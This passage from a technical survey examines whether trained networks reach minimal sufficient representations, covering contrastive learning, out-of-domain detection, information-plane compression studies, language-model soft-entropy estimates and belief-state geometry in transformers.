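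where Z_min is the minimal sufficient representation of V₁ for V₂. The last term is the information about the task that V₁ has and V₂ lacks, and Z_min loses all of it. When the views are (a, b) and (a, c) and the task T is the lawn bit b, the equation reads 1 = 0 + 1.

The equation assumes that Z_min keeps nothing about V₁ beyond what V₂ contains, which can fail when the views are noisy. For the two flipped copies of Y, Z_min is V₁ itself, because the two values of V₁ lead to different predictions of V₂. Z_min therefore loses nothing about Y, whereas the theorem implies a loss of 0.211 bits. The minimal representation still has at most as much information about any task as any other sufficient representation, because every sufficient representation determines the minimal one's groups.

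Wang and colleagues proposed rewarding the encoder for keeping more information about its input, the opposite of a bottleneck penalty. One version reconstructs each view from its representation. The other adds noise to the representation and raises a lower bound on I(Z;V), which pushes the representations of different images apart. They trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 without labels, froze it and fitted linear classifiers to several datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent.

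| Training | CIFAR-10 | Textures | Birds | Flowers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 85.8 | 29.5 | 8.9 | 42.8 | 92.4 |
| With reconstruction | 85.8 | 33.7 | 10.9 | 54.2 | 95.8 |
| With the lower bound | 85.5 | 34.5 | 10.6 | 54.1 | 95.0 |

Accuracy on the training dataset did not change, but accuracy on the other datasets rose, by more than 11 points on flowers. Colour probably accounts for part of the gain on flowers, since SimCLR's colour distortion prevents the views from sharing it. With a larger network trained on ImageNet, the gain on flowers was only about one point. Raising the reward too far lowered accuracy again.

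Supervised training gave a similar result. Adding the lower-bound reward to a CIFAR-10 classifier left its accuracy at about 93% but raised linear accuracy on flowers from 46.1% to 53.2%.

Later methods have tried to keep both shared and view-specific information by storing them separately. *Factorized Contrastive Learning* (2023) splits task information into a part the views share and a part unique to each. *Towards Comprehensive Information-theoretic Multi-view Learning* (2025) also keeps one shared code and one code per view, and drops the redundancy assumption. Other work favors discarding more information. *MEASURE* (2025) seeks minimal sufficient representations to classify sleep stages in domains absent from training, and *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) warns that strict sufficiency may require an encoder to keep too much superfluous information.

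### Whether contrastive training is minimal at all

Wang and colleagues' explanation assumes that ordinary contrastive training already produces a nearly minimal representation. Their evidence is that adding Federici and colleagues' penalty barely changed accuracy, which rose from 85.8% to 86.2% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 44.4% to 43.9% on flowers. This evidence is weak because they did not measure how much unshared information remained, and they chose the penalty's strength by accuracy on the training dataset.

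Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*, tested this more directly. They trained an image encoder to match synthetic images to lists of their known factors, such as shape, size and colour, with one factor withheld from each list. If contrastive training removed all information that the image and the list did not share, no classifier could recover the withheld factor from the image's representation.

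A linear classifier could often recover withheld information from the representations. It removed 77% of the uncertainty about a withheld shape on one dataset, but only about 10% on the other two. For withheld object colours, it removed 69% and 54%. Location was mostly hard to recover, with 8% to 16% of the uncertainty removed for a convolutional encoder and 1% to 3% for a vision transformer. Encoders kept less when they were deeper or trained at a higher temperature (a setting that softens the InfoNCE scores). These figures are lower bounds, so the encoders may have retained more.

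These results weaken Wang and colleagues' explanation for their accuracy gains but do not call the gains into question. An encoder can keep unshared detail in a form that a linear classifier uses poorly, and a reconstruction reward may improve accuracy by making that detail easier to extract.

Almudévar and colleagues consider the leftover detail a fault. Two photographs with the same caption have identical text representations, but their image representations can differ because they encode details such as the colour of the dog or the number of clouds. Across 100 random choices of withheld factors per dataset, image representations that held more of this detail were less similar in geometry to the text representations.

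Their remedy adds the squared distance between matched representations, multiplied by β, to the contrastive loss. They derive this penalty as an upper bound on all the information Z retains about its input, but it bounds only the unshared part. If both encoders output the shared bit a with the same small noise, the penalty is zero, yet Z still retains almost 1 bit about its input.

They then used captioned photographs to train a module that connects images to a frozen language model. CIDEr scores how closely generated captions match human ones, and the retrieval columns show how often the correct match ranked first.

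| β | CIDEr | Image to text | Text to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 | 64.2% | 52.3% |
| 0.01 | 92.3 | 64.0% | 52.3% |
| 0.1 | 93.0 | 63.0% | 50.4% |
| 0.3 | 90.5 | 59.6% | 47.1% |

Moderate compression slightly improved captions but made retrieval worse, so the preferred amount of compression differed between two tasks on the same images. In the synthetic experiments, the penalty lost much of its effect when the temperature was trainable. The temperature fell as β rose, and a lower temperature preserves more detail.

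### A classifier trained on one domain

Sometimes the second task appears only after deployment. A classifier for colon tissue slides may receive a chest X-ray by mistake and should flag it as foreign. Every training image is a tissue slide, so predicting the training labels doesn't require representing whether an image is one.

*Domain Feature Collapse* proves that a minimal sufficient representation contains no information about features that identify the domain when those features are independent of the ones that determine the class. This follows from the invariance theorem, since such features are nuisances. The collapse would be inevitable under supervised training, as the paper claims, only if training reached minimal sufficiency, and ordinary cross-entropy training has no compression term. The theorem also covers only the training distribution, so an encoder that is minimal on tissue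 slides could still produce unusual activations for an X-ray.

The experiments used 11 single-domain datasets, including satellite images, plant leaves and playing cards. For each dataset, the experimenters held out a third of the classes and trained on the rest, repeating this with five random selections. They tested how well the network could detect the held-out classes and images from eight unrelated datasets. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector accepted when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones, averaged over ten datasets. The first three rows use the same fine-tuned ResNet-50.

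| Detector | Held-out classes | Foreign domains |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance (adjusted for the spread of the features) | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Nearest examples, frozen pretrained features | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| Pretrained filter, then nearest examples | 64.3 | 2.5 |

The colon classifier's confidence score accepted 38.2% of handwritten digits and 96.1% of texture photographs. The paper's abstract gives 53% for digits, but that is the average over all eight foreign datasets. The proposed remedy first uses features from DINOv2, a network pretrained on varied images without labels, to compare each image with the training set. It rejects images that are too far from the training set and passes the others to a detector that uses the classifier's own features.

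These results support keeping a broader representation, but they do not show that the classifier lost all domain information. On kidney tissue, the confidence score accepted 76.6% of foreign images, while Mahalanobis distance, computed from the same network, accepted 3.8%. The network had kept most of the domain information, but the confidence score did not use it. *Domain Feature Collapse* acknowledges that poor detection does not prove that the information is absent.

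### How much to keep

The case for minimality is strongest when the target is known and fixed, because a minimal representation is then as insensitive to nuisances as sufficiency allows. When labels are few, discarding detail also leaves a classifier with fewer accidental patterns to learn, as in the Flickr experiment. If other people will receive the representation, removing private attributes before release is safer than trusting recipients to ignore them. Even then, a minimal representation can leak an attribute correlated with the target, as with the 0.278 bits it retains about the lawn.

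When the later tasks are unknown, it is usually better to keep more information, because a representation can be compressed later but lost information cannot be recovered. One broad encoder can serve many tasks, with a separate compressed representation for each. A simple case is the domain filter, which uses pretrained features to recognise the domain and specialised features to recognise the class. This approach takes extra computation and storage, and it offers no privacy if the broad representation is also released.

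## Do trained networks reach minimal sufficiency, and does it help?

Ordinary training has no term that rewards discarding information about the input. Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky argued in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015) that networks discard it anyway. They described each layer by its retained information I(X;Z) and its predictive information I(Z;Y), which together place it on a plot called the information plane. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby traced how layers of small networks move across this plane during training in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). Shwartz-Ziv's *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) summarises this training as a fast phase that reduces the training error, followed by a slow phase that compresses the representation.

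The theory joins four claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Retained information rises early in training and later falls.
2. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each update from a small batch of examples, and the noise in these estimates causes the fall.
3. The fall makes the network accurate on new data.
4. Trained layers end up on the bottleneck curve.

If all four held, ordinary training would approach minimal sufficiency, and this would help to explain why networks generalise.

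### Replies to the original experiments

Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed the first three claims in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). Their tanh networks compressed in every layer and their ReLU networks did not, yet the ReLU networks still generalised well, according to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025). Saxe and colleagues also reproduced the compression with full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise because it uses every training example at each step.

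The activation function affects the results because these studies measured information by sorting activations into bins, and that measurement depends on how tightly the activations cluster. As a tanh unit's weights grow, its outputs crowd into a few bins near −1 and 1. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so growing weights spread its positive outputs over more bins.

Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed the experiments that followed and similarly concluded that the compression in these plots is often geometric, meaning that points move closer together. A good classifier must gain information about the label at some stage, but depending on the estimator, the plot may not show even this gain.

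Geometric compression can still matter, because a later layer that adds noise or rounds its input can extract less detail from tightly clustered activations than from spread-out ones. The original plots may therefore reflect a loss of usable information about the input, even though the Shannon information does not change.

Later experiments did not settle when compression occurs. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) describes two that found compression outside small tanh networks. Gabrié and colleagues observed it with ReLU units when the input contained both relevant and irrelevant information. Wickstrøm and colleagues used a kernel-based estimator and observed a fitting phase and a compression phase in VGG16, a 16-layer image network. Because the outcome depends on the estimator, the more informative tests either make I(X;Z)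 finite or deliberately measure a different quantity.

### Measuring compression in image networks

Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, used noise to make I(X;Z) finite and short codes to make it easier to estimate. Their network was a five-layer digit classifier with a little Gaussian noise after each layer. They proceeded as follows:

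1. Train an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input from a short code, and use it to turn each digit image into four numbers.
2. After each epoch, reduce every layer's output to the four directions in which it varies most.
3. Estimate the information between the two codes, and between the layer's code and the label, with the neighbour-counting method WKL.

The experiments showed no clear large-scale compression phase. Retained information seemed to rise and fall a different number of times in different layers. The first change from rising to falling coincided with a faster drop in the training loss, whereas in the original account compression begins once the error has levelled off.

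These images vary in roughly 12 or 13 independent ways, but the code has only four numbers. Butakov and colleagues prove that this kind of code can lose any amount of mutual information. A fall in the estimate could therefore mean that the layer discarded part of the input, or that it moved that part outside its four main directions.

Maximilian Nothnagel and Bernhard Geiger estimated I(X;Z) without noise or codes in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*. Each hidden unit they measured outputs 0 or 1, so a layer of ten units has at most 1,024 patterns. The input determines the pattern, so I(X;Z) equals the entropy H(Z), which they estimated by counting how often each pattern occurred.

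Estimating entropy by counting patterns fails when there are more possible patterns than samples. In a test with 1,000 samples of independent random bits, the estimate dropped below the true entropy at about seven bits and levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. With 10,000 validation images, Nothnagel and Geiger therefore trusted the method only for layers of up to ten units. One earlier study used a layer of eight units with 8-bit activations, which would need about 10³⁵ samples by the same rule.

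One study trained 375 networks, three for each of 125 configurations, on a synthetic task with 12 input bits and on three image datasets. In a large majority of cases, the retained information ended at least 25% below its maximum. In the plotted examples, it peaked at the first epoch, so there was no initial rise. The study suggests this is because random weights give binary units varied patterns from the start, whereas small random weights leave real-valued units with similar, low activations.

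One of the digit classifiers came close to minimal sufficiency. Its last hidden layer retained only slightly more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so its activations had mostly collapsed to one pattern per digit, and the network classified 96.8% of validation images correctly. By Fano's inequality, a 3.2% error rate over ten classes means the layer lacks at most 0.31 bits of information about the label. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, by contrast, retained information fell early, faster than information about the label rose, and accuracy reached only 53.3%.

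### What a layer's output reveals about its input

The October 2026 study by Spiridonov and colleagues covers much larger networks by measuring only how much of a layer's input a decoder can rebuild from its output. At each layer of nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, they collected 40,000 input patches, the small regions that the filters read, and fitted a linear map from the layer's output back to the patch. Recoverability is the fraction of variance, R², that the map reconstructs on 8,000 new patches.

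Across the layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, recoverability fell from near 1.0 at the first to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last in seven of the nine networks. It fell only to 0.66 in MobileNetV2, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last layer.

Much of this decline comes from the layers' shapes. If a layer's input varies in 1,000 directions and its output has 128 channels, no linear map can rebuild all of the input from the output, whatever the layer's weights are. Spiridonov and colleagues divided the number of directions that hold 98% of the input's variance by the number of output channels. Recoverability fell as this ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.91 across the networks. Layers with a ratio below 1 had an R² near 1 at any depth.

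To separate the effects of training from those of architecture, they repeated the measurement with random weights. The difference between trained and random weights varied by architecture. Training both adds and removes recoverable detail. When they copied single properties of the trained weights onto random ones, copying the directions to which a layer responds raised recoverability in 11 of 13 models, while copying the strength of each response, or how often each unit is active, tended to lower it.

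These figures do not measure how much the whole network discards. In a residual network, skip connections can carry detail around a layer that loses it. Decoders with a hidden layer also recovered more than linear decoders wherever the layer under study had a real bottleneck, so the linear figures are lower bounds on what can be recovered.

### Compression and accuracy on new data

A network can reach good accuracy without compressing its input before the final classifier, as the invertible network i-RevNet does. Compression could still help where it occurs.

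Evidence is mixed on whether networks that retain less information are more accurate. In Nothnagel and Geiger's binary networks, the rank correlation between retained information and validation accuracy ranged from −0.76 for one design trained on digits to +0.86 for a design with a narrow layer trained on clothing images.

The correlation can have either sign because a representation can shrink by losing irrelevant information or by losing predictive information. In the three-bit example, going from (a, b) to a removes one bit and loses no predictive information. Replacing a with a copy that is flipped 20% of the time removes another 0.72 bits but loses two thirds of the predictive information. Something similar happened in a small network trained on clothing images, where strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered both retained information and accuracy. But underfitting cannot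 be the whole explanation, because in the digit networks with the correlation of −0.76, stronger weight decay lowered accuracy and raised retained information. Nothnagel and Geiger leave this as an open question.

The plain bottleneck criterion cannot support a theorem that compression guarantees good accuracy on new data, because the encoder itself is learned from the training set. Suppose an encoder stores a table of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and outputs the correct label for any photograph in the table and "cat" for any other. On the training set, its output is exactly minimal sufficient: it retains 3.32 bits, all about the label. On new photographs, it always outputs "cat" and is right one time in ten.

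Kawaguchi and colleagues dealt with this case in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* by adding a term for how much the encoder depends on its training data. With n training examples, their bound on the gap between test loss and training loss behaves roughly like

√( [ I(X;Z|Y) + I(encoder; training set) ] / n ).

For the table, the first term is zero on the training set, but the second is very large because the encoder reveals which photographs it was trained on. Each new training example adds an entry to the table, so the second term grows in proportion to n and the bound never shrinks. The theorem shows that low information beyond the target helps only if the encoder also reveals little about its training set. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such an encoder, and both terms are hard to estimate.

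Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, published in October, replace the encoder term with a quantity that we can compute from training runs. They prove that the dependence of the encoder on the training inputs is at most the number of bits needed to write down the network's weights. They then bound the length of that description as follows:

1. Split the training set into blocks.
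2. Before training on each block, record the log-loss of the current model on its labels, and add up these losses.
3. Subtract the final model's log-loss on the whole training set. The difference is called the prequential regret.

Suppose a network trains on four blocks of 10,000 photographs in turn, and its average loss on each block before training on it is 2.3, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8 nats per photograph. If the final model's loss is 0.01 nats per photograph, the regret is 52,000 − 400 = 51,600 nats. An encoder that only memorises never predicts the next block better than chance, so its loss on each new block stays at 2.3 nats per photograph and its regret is about 92,000 nats.

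When a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the weights. Yang and colleagues use this to derive a bound on the error on new data. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the correlation between regret and generalisation error was 0.9 or higher.

The strong correlation is unsurprising, because each block is unseen data for the model trained on the earlier blocks, so the regret sums test errors at smaller training sizes. The correlation also concerns the weights, and a network whose weights have a short description may still have layers that retain the whole input. The result supports the idea that some form of compression accompanies generalisation, but not the original claim about I(X;Z).

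### Language models as compressors

The largest test of the original theory is Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, who argue that language models learn a nearly optimal compression of their training text. Binning every component of every state would take too much memory at this scale, so they use a method called soft entropy:

1. Scale each state to length one, which leaves only its direction.
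2. Draw 100 random directions and convert the state's similarity to each into 100 weights that add up to one.
3. Average the weights over all states in a layer and compute the entropy of the result, as a fraction of its maximum, log 100.
4. Repeat this for each group of states with the same label, such as the same current token, and subtract the average entropy of the groups from the overall entropy.

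They average the result over layers. The label for I(X;Z) is the current token, or a run of up to four tokens ending with it. The label for I(Z;Y) is a run of the same length after the current token.

Conklin and colleagues applied the method to OLMo2 7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training, using 10,000 texts from C4, a crawl of the web. Information about the current token and information about the next token both rose at first. Around when the model's prediction loss began to level off, information about the current token started to fall, while information about the next token held steady. With runs of three or four tokens, both quantities fell. The same pattern appeared on two other datasets and with 50 random directions instead of 100.

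The pattern depends on the model. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 followed the same path, but the 1-billion version completed only the first phase and then drifted slowly away from the supposed optimum. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, also did not approach it. Pythia 6.9B was still expanding its representations late in training. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it was trained on only about 7% as much text as the OLMo2 models.

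They also compared 47 open models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The table gives rank correlations with the combined score.

| Quantity measured in the model | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 |
| Next-token information divided by current-token information | 0.52 |
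| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

The preference figure measures how well the direction of a model's states separates preferred responses from rejected ones, using 10,000 samples in which raters chose between two responses to a prompt. It is the strongest correlation in the study, but it does not concern compression. The preferred responses were often the more correct ones, so the figure may mainly reflect better models' ability to distinguish good answers from bad. The evidence for compression is the 0.52 and −0.38 figures, and on the instruction-following benchmark alone the correlation with the ratio was only 0.07.

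### What the language-model estimates measure

Soft entropy does not estimate Shannon's I(X;Z). If a transformer's last-token state identifies the whole prompt, as Nikolaou and colleagues prove, I(X;Z) stays at H(X) throughout training. With 100 reference directions, the soft entropy estimate cannot exceed 6.6 bits. The highest value for current-token information in any of the open models was 0.15 of this maximum, or about one bit. But *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found that linear probes in the earliest layers of other language models identify the exact token with high accuracy, which takes many more bits. Conklin and colleagues do not claim to estimate the true entropy, only a quantity that is useful for comparisons.

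The method also ignores the length of each state, although some research suggests that length mostly encodes how frequent a word is.

The short labels create a more basic problem, because a state depends on all the tokens before it, but the estimate only measures how well the states group by the current token. Suppose that early in training the states for "bank" all point in nearly the same direction, and that the model later learns to separate river banks from savings banks. The states for "bank" then spread out, so the measured information about the current token can fall even though each state holds more information about its context. This reading fits the study's other finding that better models devote a larger share of their measured information to runs of several tokens.

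Conklin and colleagues use the line I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z) as their "optimal" bound, but they acknowledge that it is generally looser than the true bottleneck curve, which they could compute only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens. In the three-bit example, the ratio of predictive to retained information cannot exceed 0.64. The minimal sufficient representation a has a ratio of 0.53, while the noisy copy of a, which is not sufficient, has a ratio of 0.62. A higher ratio therefore does not mean that a representation is closer to minimal sufficiency.

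With short labels, the line is not an upper limit. The inequality I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z) requires that Z depend on the target only through X, which fails when X is just the current token. For instance, suppose the next token always copies the token before the current one, and the current token is independent of both. A state that stores the earlier token predicts the next one perfectly but carries no information about the current one. Conklin and colleagues report that some of their four-token estimates appear to cross the line, which they attribute to sparse data.

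Their result is best read as a finding about geometry. In several large models, the directions of states group less by current token as training continues, and models with a higher ratio tend to score better. The result does not show whether the models discard any information.

### Irrelevant detail in late layers and outputs

Direct tests show that trained networks retain plenty of irrelevant information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models to say in one word whether an image contained a certain object. They trained linear probes to predict other facts about the image. One dataset had 2,400 computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects, so the researchers knew every object's shape, colour, size and material.

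The probes recovered nearly every property almost perfectly from the best layer of the residual stream, the running state to which each transformer layer adds its output. The recovered properties included the colours and number of objects that the question did not mention. The exception was the position of the object in question.

The output retained less information. Before choosing a token, a model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mostly reflected things that affect the answer, such as noise added to the image. As Fedzechkina and colleagues included more of the highest logits, they could predict the material and size of the object the question was about, even when the question did not mention those properties. They could also predict properties of other objects to some degree.

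None of these layers is minimal for the yes-or-no answer, but this is less of a failing given what the models were trained to do. A state in the middle of a conversation has to support later tokens, and a follow-up question might ask about the background. The extra logits are part of the model's own next-token distribution, so any representation that reproduces that distribution exactly must determine them. The finding matters most for privacy, because some services let users see the top logits.

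The lexicality study also tested how states represent meaning by comparing a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shares most of the sentence's words but means something else. At every depth, the models sometimes placed the sentence closer to the distractor than to the paraphrase. Instruction tuning and training for semantic similarity reduced these errors without eliminating them. The entropy of the states within a prompt fell towards the middle layers and rose again towards the output, so compression did not increase steadily with depth.

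### Belief states with a known answer

An experimenter who designs the process that generates the data can know the minimal sufficient representation exactly, without estimating I(X;Z). Hidden Markov processes are a convenient choice. They move between hidden states and emit a token at each step, and an observer sees only the tokens. The best summary of the past is usually the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) connects this to minimality by noting that two contexts with the same predictive vector, which plays the role of the belief state, cannot affect the future differently. If different belief states always imply different futures, the belief state is minimal sufficient for the whole future.

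*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who doesn't know the position in the cycle starts with a probability of 1/3 for each position. After 0 then 1, the next token must be the random bit. After 1 then 0, it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the token after it is certainly 0 in the first case and is 1 with probability 3/4 in the second. A summary that is sufficient for the whole future must therefore distinguish the two contexts.

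Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states. Each belief state gives the probabilities of the three hidden states, which add up to one, so it is a point in a triangle. The points for all possible contexts form a fractal. A linear regression from the 64 components of the residual stream to the belief states reproduced the fractal closely. The fit improved during training and held on inputs left out of the regression. Shuffling which belief state belonged to which input made the pattern collapse to the centre of the triangle.

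Their other process emits two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token prediction. The transformer's final layer did not contain all the distinctions between these states, but its layers together did. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between the true belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The network had therefore learned distinctions that its training loss does not measure directly, which makes sense because they help to predict later tokens.

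These experiments test whether a linear map can recover the belief state from the representation. Linear recoverability is a strong form of sufficiency, but the experiments don't test minimality, because the regression ignores everything outside the directions it uses. To test minimality, one could train a probe to distinguish contexts that lead to the same belief state, and the probe should fail if the representation is minimal.

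Later studies found similar structure elsewhere. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks contain the same geometry. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) studies a task where the sufficient summary is a running log-odds, as in Chedid's two-rule sequence. The paper points out that the theory of optimal prediction does not predict how a trained network will treat sequences outside its training data.

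The evidence is thinner for natural text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a language model trained on text steered by a hidden variable with eight values. A linear map could read the best possible estimate of the variable from the model's states, though with more noise than an ideal observer would have. One control model that had seen the same eight values just as often could also estimate the current value fairly well after enough tokens. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a large pretrained model for similar structures without planting anything. Three of 13 candidates, and none of the artificial comparison clusters, passed its main test, which checks whether position within a candidate's shape predicts better than the best single feature.

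### Testing sufficiency and minimality together

In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Ishan Kalburge and Máté Lengyel tested networks for both sufficiency and minimality. Their tasks imitate problems that brains solve under uncertainty, and each has a known formula for the correct posterior, the probability distribution of the unknown quantity given the input. In one task, a network must estimate a stimulus from the noisy responses of two groups of 50 simulated neurons. The overall strength of each group's response is a nuisance variable that changes from trial to trial. If the neurons' preferred stimuli are evenly spaced and their responses equally broad, the posterior depends on the 100 spike counts almost entirely through their total and their sum weighted by each neuron's preferred stimulus.

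For each trained network, Kalburge and Lengyel froze the hidden layer and trained two probes on it, one to output the posterior and one to reconstruct the input. A representation passes both tests if the first probe succeeds and the second fails. They compared the results with those from a "copycat" layer, which holds the raw input, and from a layer built to encode only the posterior.

The trained networks passed the sufficiency test but not the minimality test. The posterior could be decoded from the hidden layer, but the input could also be reconstructed from it almost as easily as from the copycat. The result was the same in a second task, where the network had to estimate the sum of two stimuli.

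One exception arose when the experimenters trained the network only on weak responses and tested it on stronger ones as well. At first, the posterior could be decoded accurately from the hidden layer. The layer then gradually compressed its input, which made the representation less sufficient because it lost information about the uncertainty. By the end, it matched a layer that estimates the stimulus well but assumes the same uncertainty on every trial.

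Recurrent networks did worse on both sufficiency and minimality. They had to track a hidden value through 40 noisy measurements. The best possible method for this task is the Kalman filter, which weighs each new measurement against the current estimate according to their reliability. The networks, with 13 hidden units, estimated the value accurately and forgot some older measurements, but they kept far more information about them than the Kalman filter does. The posterior was harder to decode from these networks than from either comparison layer. Sufficiency and minimality deteriorated during training, even with only five hidden units.

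Whether the networks' representations are sufficient depends on the target. The networks were trained to minimise squared error, and for that loss the minimal representation is the posterior mean, without the spread. A feedforward network that discards the uncertainty is therefore still sufficient for its training task. The uncertainty is more useful in a recurrent network, because it affects how much weight the next measurement should get. The representations aren't minimal for either target, because reconstructing all 100 spike counts requires far more information than the posterior mean or the full posterior contains.
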